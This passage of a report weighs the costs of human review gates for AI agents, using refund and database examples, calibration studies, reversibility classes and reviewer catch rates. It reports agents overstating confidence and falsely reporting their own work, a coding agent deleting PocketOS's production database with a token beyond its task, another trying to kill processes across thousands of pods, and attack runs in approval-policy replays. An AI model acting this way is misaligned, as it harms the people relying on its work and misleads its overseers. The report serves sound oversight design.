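Suppose 60 of the 300 daily refunds are for more than $100 and average $400, while the other 240 average $50. The large refunds are wrong 4 per cent of the time, perhaps because they involve several items and partial returns, and the small ones 0.25 per cent of the time. The average error probability is still 1 per cent and the average refund is $120, so multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of $1.20 per refund, or $360 a day. The actual expected loss is $990 a day, of which $960 comes from the large refunds.

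At an error rate of 4 per cent, the refund amount at which a gate breaks even falls from $333 to about $83. Every refund above $100 exceeds that, so the company should review them all, which costs $120 a day and saves $576. The $83 threshold does not apply to the small refunds, whose error rate is 0.25 per cent. At that rate, a refund would have to exceed $1,333 to justify a review, so the company should let all the small ones run. Its cutoff therefore moves from $333 to $100.

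To estimate the error rates for large and small refunds, the auditor has to sample the two groups separately, which leaves her with a smaller sample of each. If she finds 2 errors in 60 large refunds, the upper bound on their error rate is about 10 per cent, so she would need several days of audits to estimate the rate more precisely.

### The agent's stated confidence

An agent can also state how confident it is in each action. Its confidence is *calibrated* if, of the actions it rates 90 per cent likely to be right, 90 per cent turn out right. A calibrated agent would give the company a separate p for every refund.

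Current agents mostly claim too much. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 programming tasks and then estimate the chance that each finished solution was correct:

| Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

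They cite Barkan and colleagues (2025), who also found overconfidence in every model they tested on coding tasks. Telling the model to look for bugs instead of asking whether the solution was correct reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points.

A company can use past results to correct an agent's overconfidence. If audits show that refunds marked "99 per cent sure" are wrong 3 per cent of the time, it should use 3 per cent as the error probability, which lowers the break-even refund for that group from $333 to $111. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of eliciting confidence and found that the scores were useful for ranking cases but needed recalibration before they could be read as probabilities.

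Recalibration can't improve the ranking. A common measure of ranking is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, where 50 per cent is no better than a coin toss. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a statistical correction cut the typical gap between stated and actual success from 42 percentage points to 1, but the ranking measure was only 58 per cent. If an agent succeeded on 35 per cent of tasks and gave every task a 35 per cent chance of success, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its estimates wouldn't help anyone choose which tasks to review.

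Newer models do somewhat better on other work. In tests by Chatrath and colleagues, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the ranking measure ranged from 56 to 71 per cent. These differences affected how much review each agent needed. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent, but GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2 per cent of cases to a person to reach the 76 per cent target, compared with 29.6 per cent for Sonnet 5. These review rates assume that the human reviewer resolves 90 per cent of cases correctly, which the study did not measure.

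Training may also help. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for stating a confidence that matched whether the whole task succeeded. In a simulated household environment, the average gap between confidence and outcome fell from 42 percentage points to below 12. The trained agent was better at recognising tasks it would fail than at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

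Stated confidence could therefore help the company choose which refunds to review, but it offers no quick way to remove the database gate. To let a change run because the agent claims to be 99.95 per cent sure, the company would have to show that changes with that score are wrong less than 0.095 per cent of the time. That would take about 3,150 audits of such changes, with no errors found.

### Mistakes that many actions share

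The rule of three treats every audited action as an independent trial, but an agent that misreads a clause in the returns policy will make the same mistake on every refund the clause covers. Tang and colleagues found that breakdowns tended to persist from one session to the next in the same code repository. Within a single run, an early mistake can affect everything that follows. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace 95 failed runs back to their first fault, which typically occurred 18 per cent of the way through the run.

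Suppose the five database changes each day all come from one job and are either all correct or all wrong. After 630 clean days, the company has 3,150 clean changes but only 630 separate trials. The upper bound is then 3/630, or about 0.48 per cent, which is five times the break-even point. Lowering it to 0.095 per cent would take 3,150 clean days, or more than eight years.

When cases from the same patient, customer or account are related, Chatrath and colleagues recommend counting that larger unit instead of each case. Hathidara acknowledges that this kind of dependence makes the confidence intervals too narrow in his results from recorded runs, where all the steps of a run share one outcome.

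### After a change of model, prompt or task

An estimate of p applies to one version of the agent doing one kind of work. Chatrath and colleagues describe what a company has to redo when something changes. If only the review cost changes, it can recalculate from its existing records. If the definition of an error changes, it can score the old records again, provided they contain everything the new definition needs. If the agent, its tools or the mix of cases changes, it has to run the tests again. A new prompt also requires new tests, because it can change what the agent does.

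Error rates still need to be estimated when the model improves. Tang and colleagues found that the overall rate of breakdowns fell over time, but a growing share of them were violations of explicit instructions and false reports about the agent's own work. A new version could therefore make fewer mistakes and still do more damage in total, if the remaining mistakes are more serious.

If the company updates its database agent every six months, each version makes only about 900 changes. Even if all of them are correct, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.33 per cent, more than three times the break-even point, so live work alone will never justify removing the gate. The company could get more evidence by running each new version on thousands of old requests in a copy of the database, though this would miss any error that arises only in the live system. It could also include results from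 the old version in the prior at a reduced weight, but the choice of weight is a matter of judgement.

An action's error rate can rise even when nobody has changed the agent. For example, the order system might start returning old addresses. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) lists such "silent tool degradation" among the failures that standard metrics don't detect. Small regular audits are therefore still useful for actions that run without human review.

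### Error rates in ordinary use and under attack

Companies rarely publish error rates for agents in use. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that companies usually keep deployment data private, and that 74 per cent of deployed agents rely mainly on people for evaluation.

The Utah pilot is an exception, although the sample is small and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. Before the results came in, Fortune (2026) reported the company's claim that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2 per cent of the time. The claim seems to rest on a study of a different task from renewing prescriptions. In that study, which Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes, the system's treatment plans for urgent-care patients matched the clinician's in 99 per cent of cases. Using the implied 0.8 per cent as the error probability for renewals would have underestimated it by a factor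 of about four under the lenient definition and eleven under the strict one.

According to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), physicians review the agent's output for the first 250 patients. If each patient had one renewal and the physicians never disagreed with the agent, these reviews would have shown only that p was below 1.2 per cent. For the next phase, Healthesystems describes a review of every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare describes a 10 per cent sample. A thousand reviews without a disagreement would lower the bound to 0.3 per cent, but a sample of 100 could not lower it below about 3 per cent.

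The coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied averaged about 0.8 visible breakdowns each. One session can include many actions, so this figure is not an error probability per action. Tang and colleagues also report that 90.5 per cent of breakdowns required extra effort from the programmer or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage. However, a language model rated the severity, and its ratings matched those of human experts in only 64 per cent of a test sample.

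Adversarial tests measure the probability of error when someone is deliberately trying to make the agent fail, which differs from the probability in ordinary use. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reports the two separately. It reports no serious safety incidents after about three months and rates the disagreements between agent and physician as "minor-to-moderate risk" or lower. It also reports that outside testers found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use, but describes harm to typical users as much less likely because of the pilot's safeguards.

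To include attacks in p, a company multiplies the attackers' success rate by the share of requests that are attacks. If 1 refund request in 1,000 came from a fraudster and the agent paid 30 per cent of them, attacks would add 0.03 percentage points to p. If the company instead used 30 per cent as p for every refund, the break-even amount would fall to about $11 and nearly all refunds would go to review. But the share of attacks can rise suddenly once a fraudster finds a method that works, and fraudsters will probably ask for large refunds. The company should therefore estimate fraud separately and update that estimate more often than the one for ordinary mistakes.

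## Pricing the damage: blast radius and reversibility

The $60,000 loss from a wrong database change was another assumption. A company can instead estimate the loss from how many orders, customers or records the error affects, how much it harms each one, how long it lasts, how much recovery costs and what can't be recovered. Some of these are cheap to reduce, and doing so can make a review gate unnecessary.

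### Adding up the loss

For an error that keeps doing harm until somebody fixes it, the loss is

L = (units affected per hour × harm per unit × hours until it is fixed) + cost of recovery + unrecoverable loss

The hours include the time until someone notices the error and the time the repair takes. Some errors, such as an email sent to the wrong people, do all their harm at once. For those, the number of people affected times the harm to each replaces the hourly part.

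Suppose the company takes 100 orders an hour, and each order that passes through a faulty database costs it $20 in corrections and lost sales. The loss depends heavily on how the company repairs the database. It can rebuild the data by hand, or save a copy just before each change and practise restoring it.

| Part of the loss | Rebuilding by hand | Tested restore |
|---|---|---|
| Time until somebody notices | 1 hour | 1 hour |
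| Time to repair the database | 20 hours | 15 minutes |
| Orders affected | 2,100 | 125 |
| Harm at $20 an order | $42,000 | $2,500 |
| Staff time for recovery | $8,000 | $500 |
| Records that nobody can recover | $10,000 | $0 |
| Total loss (L) | $60,000 | $3,000 |

With a tested restore, the gate is no longer worth its cost. At an error probability of 0.5 per cent and a catch rate of 0.7, a review saves an average of 0.005 × 0.7 × $3,000, or $10.50, but still costs $40. Even a reviewer who caught every error would save an average of only $15 per change.

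The break-even error probability rises from 0.095 per cent to 1.9 per cent. Showing that the agent is good enough to work without a gate would then take about 156 clean audits, or a month of changes, instead of 3,150.

Most of the remaining loss comes from the hour before anyone notices the fault. If it went unnoticed for more than about five hours, the loss would exceed $11,400 and the gate would be worth its cost again. A company that relies on restoring its data therefore also needs a way to detect faults quickly, such as an alert when orders fail.

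The number of units affected depends on what the agent's tools can reach, which may be far more than its task requires. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long session in which the company's coding agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which run a computing cluster's software. The agent had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. According to Anthropic, its automated filter stopped the commands before they ran.

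Anthropic does not say what the deletions would have cost. Suppose they had hit 400 GPUs that cost $3 an hour each. The company would have lost $7,200 of computing if the jobs had last saved their progress six hours earlier, and $288,000 if they had last saved it ten days earlier. The number of machines is the same in both cases, so blast radius alone is a poor guide to the loss.

Anthropic also graded the harm in recorded sessions from 0 to 10. On its scale, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7 and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The scores help to rank incidents, but a company can't use them as L, because a 10 might cost twice as much as a 7 or a thousand times as much.

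### Restoration, compensation and disclosure

People use "undo" for remedies that leave very different losses. *Restoration* puts everything back as it was. *Compensation* makes up for the error with a further action. If the company charges a customer twice and refunds the second charge, she may still have paid an overdraft fee in the meantime. *Disclosure* cannot be undone. If an agent emails a customer's address to a stranger, the company can delete its own copy of the message, but the stranger still knows the address.

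Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, turn these distinctions into five classes, each with a suggested policy. The examples here apply their definitions to an online shop:

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Reading an order | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved state that no outsider has seen change | Editing a draft that has a version history | Act, then notify |
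| R2, compensable | A known further step at a limited cost | Charging a customer twice | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Refunding the wrong customer, who must agree to pay it back | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would work | Emailing a customer's address to a stranger | Never act alone |

They set three conditions for exact restoration:

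1. The company has a full record of the earlier state.
2. Whoever the agent is working for can write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log of every change may meet only the first condition. A database change that sets the wrong prices can meet all three at first but fail the third an hour later, after customers have ordered at those prices.

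Other research classifies reversibility slightly differently. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which proposes a system for agents that operate ordinary apps, counts a completed financial settlement as irreversible. When a user asks to roll back, the system shows which steps it can reverse and marks the effects it cannot, so the user doesn't mistake a partial undo for a full one. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also calls an action irreversible when compensation exists but is prohibitively expensive.

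An action's reversibility class shows which parts of L remain after recovery, but not how large they are. An email with the wrong opening hours is irreversible once the customer has read it, yet it may cost the company only a few dollars. Waghmare and Sufi caution that classifying reversibility does not replace assessing severity.

The cutoff for refunds changes if some of the money can be recovered. The earlier figure of $333 applies when a wrong refund loses the whole amount. Suppose instead that 40 per cent of customers return the money when asked and that asking costs $5. A wrong refund of amount A then loses 0.6A + $5 on average, so the cutoff rises to about $547.

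Limiting the blast radius can reduce the loss from a disclosure, but a backup cannot. If the agent emails out a file of 10,000 customers' details and each customer costs $5 in notices and support, the company loses $50,000. If the agent's email tool can attach at most ten records, the same mistake costs $50.

### How reliable are the labels?

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Their registry lists 333 tools (62 per cent) as having no effect. Of the 203 that change something, it lists 115 (57 per cent) as irreversible. Anthropic's earlier estimate that only 0.8 per cent of tool calls were irreversible is compatible with this, because the registry counts available tools and Anthropic counted how often agents used them.

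The labels are drafts that the researchers prepared with AI assistance. To check them, Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. Only 75 ratings matched the registry. Sufi put 67 tools in a higher class, meaning harder to reverse, and 6 in a lower one.

The disagreements were mostly in the middle of the scale. Sufi agreed with 28 of the 34 "no effect" labels in the sample and 30 of the 34 "irreversible" ones, but with only 1 of the 31 "restorable" ones. Some disagreements came from different assumptions about whether outsiders might have seen the change and who could reverse it. Doubt about the "restorable" label is the worst kind for a company, because agents can make "restorable" changes without asking.

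The check was not independent, because Sufi is a coauthor of the study and approved 139 of the ratings in batches, based on an AI system's suggestions. So the paper says that the match rate does not measure the registry's accuracy. A company could use the registry as a list of tools to investigate, but it would have to test the restorable ones itself.

Tool developers can also attach hints to a tool, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi compared these hints with the registry for 481 tools and found differences for 118. In 61 cases, the difference would have changed whether the agent had to ask for approval. The hints cannot describe an action that the company can compensate for at a known cost, so they leave out much of the information that L requires.

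The researchers also used 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see when different policies would have required approval, without running the agent again. Once the agent had read any data, their own policy required approval for any action that could send information to a destination not on an approved list. The table compares this policy with two simpler ones. The attack column covers the 29 runs in which an attack succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible.

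| Policy | Requests for approval in 1,209 ordinary runs | Attack actions held for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before severe actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Ask before any action that writes | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| Waghmare and Sufi's policy | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

Their policy held 11 more attack actions for review than the rule about writing did, all because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible data leak. It did not reduce the number of reviews. Saving copies of files before the agent changed them would have removed only one of the 1,904 requests, because very few of the actions that needed approval in these runs were private file edits that a backup could cover. The replay has no data on losses or on whether a reviewer would have decided correctly, so it cannot show whether any of the three policies is worth its cost.

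### When restoring data erases later work

A restore can bring back the right data but also erase later work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a text file, and another paragraph was edited afterwards. Restoring the saved copy removed both edits in all four versions of the file they tested.

Two other methods were more careful. The first did not restore any file that had changed since the agent's edit, which protected the later work but left the agent's mistake in place. The second compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version. It removed the agent's edit and kept the later one when they were in separate paragraphs, but left the file unchanged when both had changed the same line.

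The same problem appeared in a small database. An agent created a table, somebody added a row to it, and the researchers undid the agent's action by deleting the table. The database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, but the new row was gone. Restoring only the values the agent had changed avoided this kind of loss, as long as nobody had altered the same row since.

The $3,000 estimate assumes that the company saves a copy just before each change and logs later orders so it can add them back. With only a nightly backup and no log, a restore would erase an average of 12 hours of orders, or 1,200 orders. At $20 each, they would add $24,000 to the loss, for a total of $27,000. A review would then save $94.50 on average, so it would again be worth its $40 cost.

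The circumstances of an action can matter as much as the tool. When the researchers closed a browser tab that held unsaved text in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All these tests used small artificial examples chosen to probe particular claims, and none involved people editing at the same time. The tests show some ways recovery can fail, but not how often it does.

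### A backup that disappeared with the data

In April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking management software for car rental businesses. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026, Euronews) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

According to Ta Nea's *Αδιανόητο* (2026), the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using an access token with full permissions that somebody had created for another purpose. An estimate of blast radius based on the agent's task would have covered only test data, but the token extended the actual blast radius to the live database.

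Jacobs (2026) reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that PocketOS's backups were on the same volume as its live data. The newest copy the company could still use was three months old, and its founder, Jer Crane, spent hours with customers reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Ta Nea reports that Railway's chief executive restored the data within an hour on the Sunday evening, from emergency copies that Railway did not offer to the public. Crane confirmed the recovery the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) also describes the data as restored, apparently in full. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, explains that the company keeps these copies at another site in case of hardware failure or a natural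 disaster.

PocketOS could not have counted on this when estimating its loss. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a different volume deleted earlier that month, a Railway employee told the customer that deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, was immediate and permanent. Customers who deleted a volume through the website's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used the API, so as far as customers knew, its deletion was irreversible.

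The operations company can include the chance of a failed restore in its estimate. If the restore works with probability s, the average loss is

L = s × $3,000 + (1 − s) × $60,000

The gate costs more than it saves once L falls below about $11,400, which happens only if the restore works at least 85 per cent of the time. Running 19 practice restores with no failures would show this at 95 per cent confidence, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

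However, practice restores don't show whether the agent's mistake would also destroy the backup. If one wrong change in five did, the average loss would be $14,400 and the gate would be worth its cost. The company could keep its backups in an account that the agent's credentials can't reach. If it doesn't, it should at least keep a gate on the commands that can delete storage.

### Backups, delays and staged release

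A tested restore is one of several safeguards that can partly replace a gate. *Delayed execution* makes an action wait for a fixed time, during which anyone can cancel it. *Staged release* applies a change to a small share of customers first and extends it to the rest if nothing goes wrong.

For the five database changes a day, suppose that:

- the tested restore costs $100 a day and always works
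- a delay costs $20 per change, and someone cancels 40 per cent of the wrong changes in time
- staged release costs $10 per change and starts with 5 per cent of customers, and staff notice 90 per cent of wrong changes at that stage, when they have done 5 per cent of the damage

| Safeguard | Daily cost | Expected daily loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Delay | $100 | $900 | $1,000 |
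| Review gate | $200 | $450 | $650 |
| Staged release | $50 | $218 | $268 |
| Tested restore | $100 | $75 | $175 |
| Tested restore and gate | $300 | $23 | $323 |

With no other safeguard, the gate saves the company $850 a day. Once the company has a tested restore, adding the gate loses the company $148 a day. A gate's value therefore depends on which other safeguards are in place, and a company that estimates each safeguard separately will buy too many. This comparison uses averages, which are less reliable for losses large enough to end the company.

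The restore system would be cheaper than the gate even at almost $575 a day. But most of the cost of backups is fixed, whereas the company pays for each review. If the agent made fewer than about six database changes a week, the gate would be cheaper than a $100-a-day restore system, unless the company needed the backups anyway to protect against hardware faults and staff mistakes.

Delay does poorly in the table because few people notice a wrong change that hasn't happened yet. It works better for deletions, where the software can hide the data immediately and destroy it later. People then notice that something is missing while they can still restore it. After the PocketOS incident, Railway (2026) extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. Abdelwahab describes the general approach as making destructive actions slow and recovery fast.

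Delay can also be worthwhile for refunds that are too small to justify a review. Reviewing an $85 refund would cost $2 and save 51 cents. Suppose the company instead holds each refund until the end of the day, when its accounting staff already check the day's payments and would spot 30 per cent of wrong refunds. This saves about 26 cents per refund, so it is worthwhile if paying slightly later costs the company 10 cents in goodwill.

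Staged release works only for changes that the company can divide. For example, the company can apply a new pricing rule to 5 per cent of customers, but it can't test whether anyone needs a table by deleting 5 per cent of it. Railway's "staged changes" feature is, in this report's terms, a review gate rather than a staged release. It collects proposed changes and applies none until someone has had a chance to look at them and deploys them.

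A restore cannot undo a disclosure, and staged release only reduces the number of people who receive the information. A delay before sending can prevent the disclosure altogether if somebody notices the mistake in time.

### The value of waiting

A delay can also help when nobody has made a mistake, because the company may soon know more. Economists call this benefit *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying a decision to commit to an irreversible action. The OECD credits the idea to Henry (1974) and to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They were writing about environmental damage. For example, a government that leaves a valley wild can still build a dam there later, but it can't undo the damage once it has flooded the valley.

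Suppose the database agent proposes to delete an old archive of customer records that costs $500 a quarter to store. The company looks two quarters ahead. There is a 10 per cent chance that a tax inspection in the second quarter will require the archive, and not having it would cost $6,000. By the end of the first quarter, the company will know whether the inspection will happen.

Deleting the archive now saves $1,000 in storage and has an expected loss of $600, for an expected net gain of $400. Keeping it for both quarters gains nothing, so deletion is the better choice in a simple comparison of the two.

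But the company can also pay for storage for one quarter and then delete the archive only if there will be no inspection. Waiting has a 90 per cent chance of saving the second quarter's $500, so its expected gain is $450, which is $50 more than that of deleting now.

The quasi-option value is the amount that the information adds to the value of waiting. If the company waited a quarter and learned nothing, deletion would save only $500 and still risk an average loss of $600, so the company would keep the archive and gain nothing. With the information, waiting is worth $450, so the quasi-option value is $450. Waiting is worthwhile because this exceeds the $400 that the company gives up by not deleting at once. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, relates the idea to a similar business problem, in which a firm can make an irreversible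 investment now or wait one period to learn more about the returns.

If the chance of an inspection is below about 9 per cent, the company should delete the archive now. Between about 9 and 17 per cent, waiting is better, although deleting now looks better in the simple comparison. Above about 17 per cent, deleting now looks worse even in the simple comparison.

There is no premium for waiting in three situations:

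- **The company can reverse the action at no cost.** If it could restore the deleted archive whenever it needed to, it could delete the archive now and still respond to the inspection.
- **No useful information is coming.** As the OECD points out, delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve the uncertainty.
- **The information would not change the decision.** If being without the archive cost only $300, the company would delete it even if an inspection were certain, because storage costs more than that.

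An ordinary review gate would not capture this value, because a reviewer who has to approve or reject the deletion today knows no more about next quarter's inspection than anyone else. She would need the option to postpone the decision, and the company would need to bring it back to her when the news arrives.

Making the action reversible may be cheaper still. If the company could move the archive to slower storage for $50 a quarter, it would save $450 in the first quarter and could decide whether to delete the archive in the second. The expected gain would be $945, more than twice the gain from either deleting the archive now or leaving it in its current storage until then.

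## Measuring what a review costs and how many errors it catches

The running example assumes that a review costs $2 for a refund and $40 for a database change, and that the reviewer catches 60 or 70 per cent of errors. A company can measure both. It can calculate the cost mostly from timestamps and wages. The catch rate is harder to measure, because the gate's log records a missed error like any other approval. In recent experiments, people mostly caught fewer than 60 per cent of errors.

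### The parts of the review cost

Besides reading time, interruption and delay, the review cost includes the cost of preparing evidence for the reviewer. If her time costs $60 an hour, or $1 a minute, the assumed costs could break down like this:

| Part of the cost | Draft edit | Refund | Database change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | $0.75 | $1.25 | $30 |
| Interruption | $0.15 | $0.25 | $5 |
| Delay | $0.05 | $0.30 | $3 |
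| Evidence | $0.05 | $0.20 | $2 |
| Total (c) | $1 | $2 | $40 |

A company that counted only reading time would set the refund cutoff at $208 instead of $333, and would review many refunds that it should let through unreviewed.

The gate's log can measure review time by recording when the reviewer opens a request and when she decides. The log overstates her time if she leaves a request open over lunch, and understates it if she looks up the order before opening the request. Timing a few dozen reviews in person would show the size of the error. The company should use the average time, not the median. If nine refunds take 45 seconds each and the tenth takes almost six minutes because she has to phone the warehouse, the median is 45 seconds but the average is 75 seconds.

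**Interruption.** After a review, the reviewer needs time to get back into her other work. The company can estimate this time by sending her requests one at a time on randomly chosen days and in batches on the others, then comparing how much other work she finishes. If she loses five minutes to each interruption and reviews 20 refunds in one sitting, each refund's share is 15 seconds, or 25 cents. For a database change that arrives alone, the interruption cost is the full $5.

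**The cost of delay** is the waiting time multiplied by the cost of each hour's wait. Suppose that for every hour a refund waits, 1 customer in 50 writes to ask where the money is, and each reply costs $5. Each hour then costs an average of 10 cents per refund, so a three-hour wait costs 30 cents. The waiting time depends on how many requests are ahead in the queue.

The cost of a review includes the software that gathers evidence for the reviewer. For a refund, the software has to fetch the customer's message and the order history. For a database change, it might run the change on a copy of the database and list the rows that differ. If the database tool costs $3,650 a year to maintain, it adds $2 to the cost of reviewing each of the year's 1,825 changes. The same sum spread over a year's refunds would add about 3 cents to each review.

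Some of the best evidence of an agent's mistakes may be in its own records. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something in the record contradicted the agent's mistake before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only 7. Showing reviewers that contradiction could save them from reading the whole record. However, a language model judged what counted as a contradiction, and no human has checked its judgements.

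The gate's log also leaves out work that people do before the agent proposes anything. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that developers begin overseeing an agent before they write a prompt, when they configure its limits, and continue while they plan the task with it. The company should include this work in c only if it would stop doing the work without the gate.

### How long reviews take

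Published review times are scarce. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft prototype. In the last study, participants judging answers that the agent had found on the web took an average of 233 seconds per answer with a display like the prototype's own and 221 seconds with a redesigned one. At $1 a minute, either review would cost a little under $4. These times partly reflect a soft limit of five minutes per answer. In an earlier study without that limit, the averages for three other displays ranged from 390 to 525 seconds, but those participants were also thinking aloud and writing down their reasons.

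People may spend less time on reviews when nobody is studying them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that several skipped the agent's stated reasoning or gave up on it because it took too much time or attention. How closely they watched the agent depended on risk, complexity, trust and time pressure. A company that times its reviews in a quiet week could therefore overestimate how much its reviewers read before a deadline.

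### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, each of which asks them to allow a single command. It suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex, but acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe.

The approval rate depends on how often the agent is wrong as well as on how carefully people read:

approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − d)

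A reviewer's approval rate doesn't measure how many errors she catches. If 3 per cent of commands are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves the other 97 per cent. A reviewer who rejects 3 commands in every 100 at random has the same approval rate but catches, on average, only 3 per cent of the errors.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. But a user may reject a sound plan because she has changed her mind about what she wants, and she has much less to object to in a routine command to list files. Measuring the catch rate requires actions the company already knows to be wrong.

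### One dangerous command in each session

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment of this kind. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

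The testers caught the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 per cent. They caught about 17 per cent of commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those after 50 or more other prompts.

With so many testers, chance could account for an error of only about 2 percentage points. The larger doubts concern what the figure measures:

- The testers were not working on their own code, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about.
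- A permission prompt is short, and people can approve it in seconds.
- Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people. If testers who clicked quickly also got through more prompts, part of the fall may reflect who they were and not how tired they had become.
- Anthropic was evaluating its own product. It used the result to argue for replacing the prompts with its automated filter, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

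People may be more careful with their own databases but less careful when nobody is evaluating them.

Reviewing a database change costs $40. At a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, it would save an average of 0.005 × 0.136 × $60,000, or $40.80. At 17 per cent it would save $51, and at 5 per cent only $15. Review breaks even at a catch rate of 13.3 per cent, so judging by the experiment, reviewing database changes seems barely worth the cost.

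But this calculation combines the catch rate of a quick click with the cost of a 30-minute review. A quick click might cost only 50 cents, far less than the $40.80 it would save. The longer review costs $39.50 more, so it would have to catch at least 27 per cent of errors to be the better choice. Anthropic's experiment did not measure how many errors people catch when they spend half an hour reading. It also did not test subtle mistakes, which people giving a quick click might catch even less often than an obviously dangerous command.

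### What people miss when they look longer

The studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues come closer to a careful review, though each had only 12 participants, all from one large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with Magentic-UI and could correct the agent as it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find the real one. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

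The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work:

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Written summary with links to evidence | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Participants who missed an error often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart can easily give that impression, because it can show sensible steps without showing that the agent carried one out badly. But the ranking is only suggestive, because each display came with different tasks and each percentage is based on few judgements, about two dozen for the wrong answers and about 12 for the right ones.

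For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record of the agent's steps. Overall accuracy rose from 73 to 77 per cent, which they did not consider a meaningful difference. Their figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54 per cent) with either display, and that the gain came entirely from fewer false rejections, which fell from 2 in 24 to none. With the new display, participants took 230 seconds to find an error instead of 271, but when they missed one, they were more confident in their judgement, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. A company that judged a new approval screen by its reviewers' confidence could therefore wrongly conclude that they were catching more errors.

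*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) found similar overconfidence among 36 people supervising a coding agent. Each completed six programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39 per cent. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 that they missed. The catch rate also varied greatly:

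- It ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another.
- Beginners in Python resolved 17 per cent of the defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.
- It rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions performed. The feedback may have helped, but so may practice.

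A reviewer at a gate only has to reject a bad action, not repair it, so she might do somewhat better than these figures. But a single catch rate for "human review" is clearly too crude. The company needs a rate specific to its own reviewers and the kinds of mistake its agent makes.

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the extra time probably went into fixing the code, so the study does not show that five more minutes of reading would double the catch rate. Still, review cost and catch rate are likely to rise together, so the company has to decide how long a review should last.

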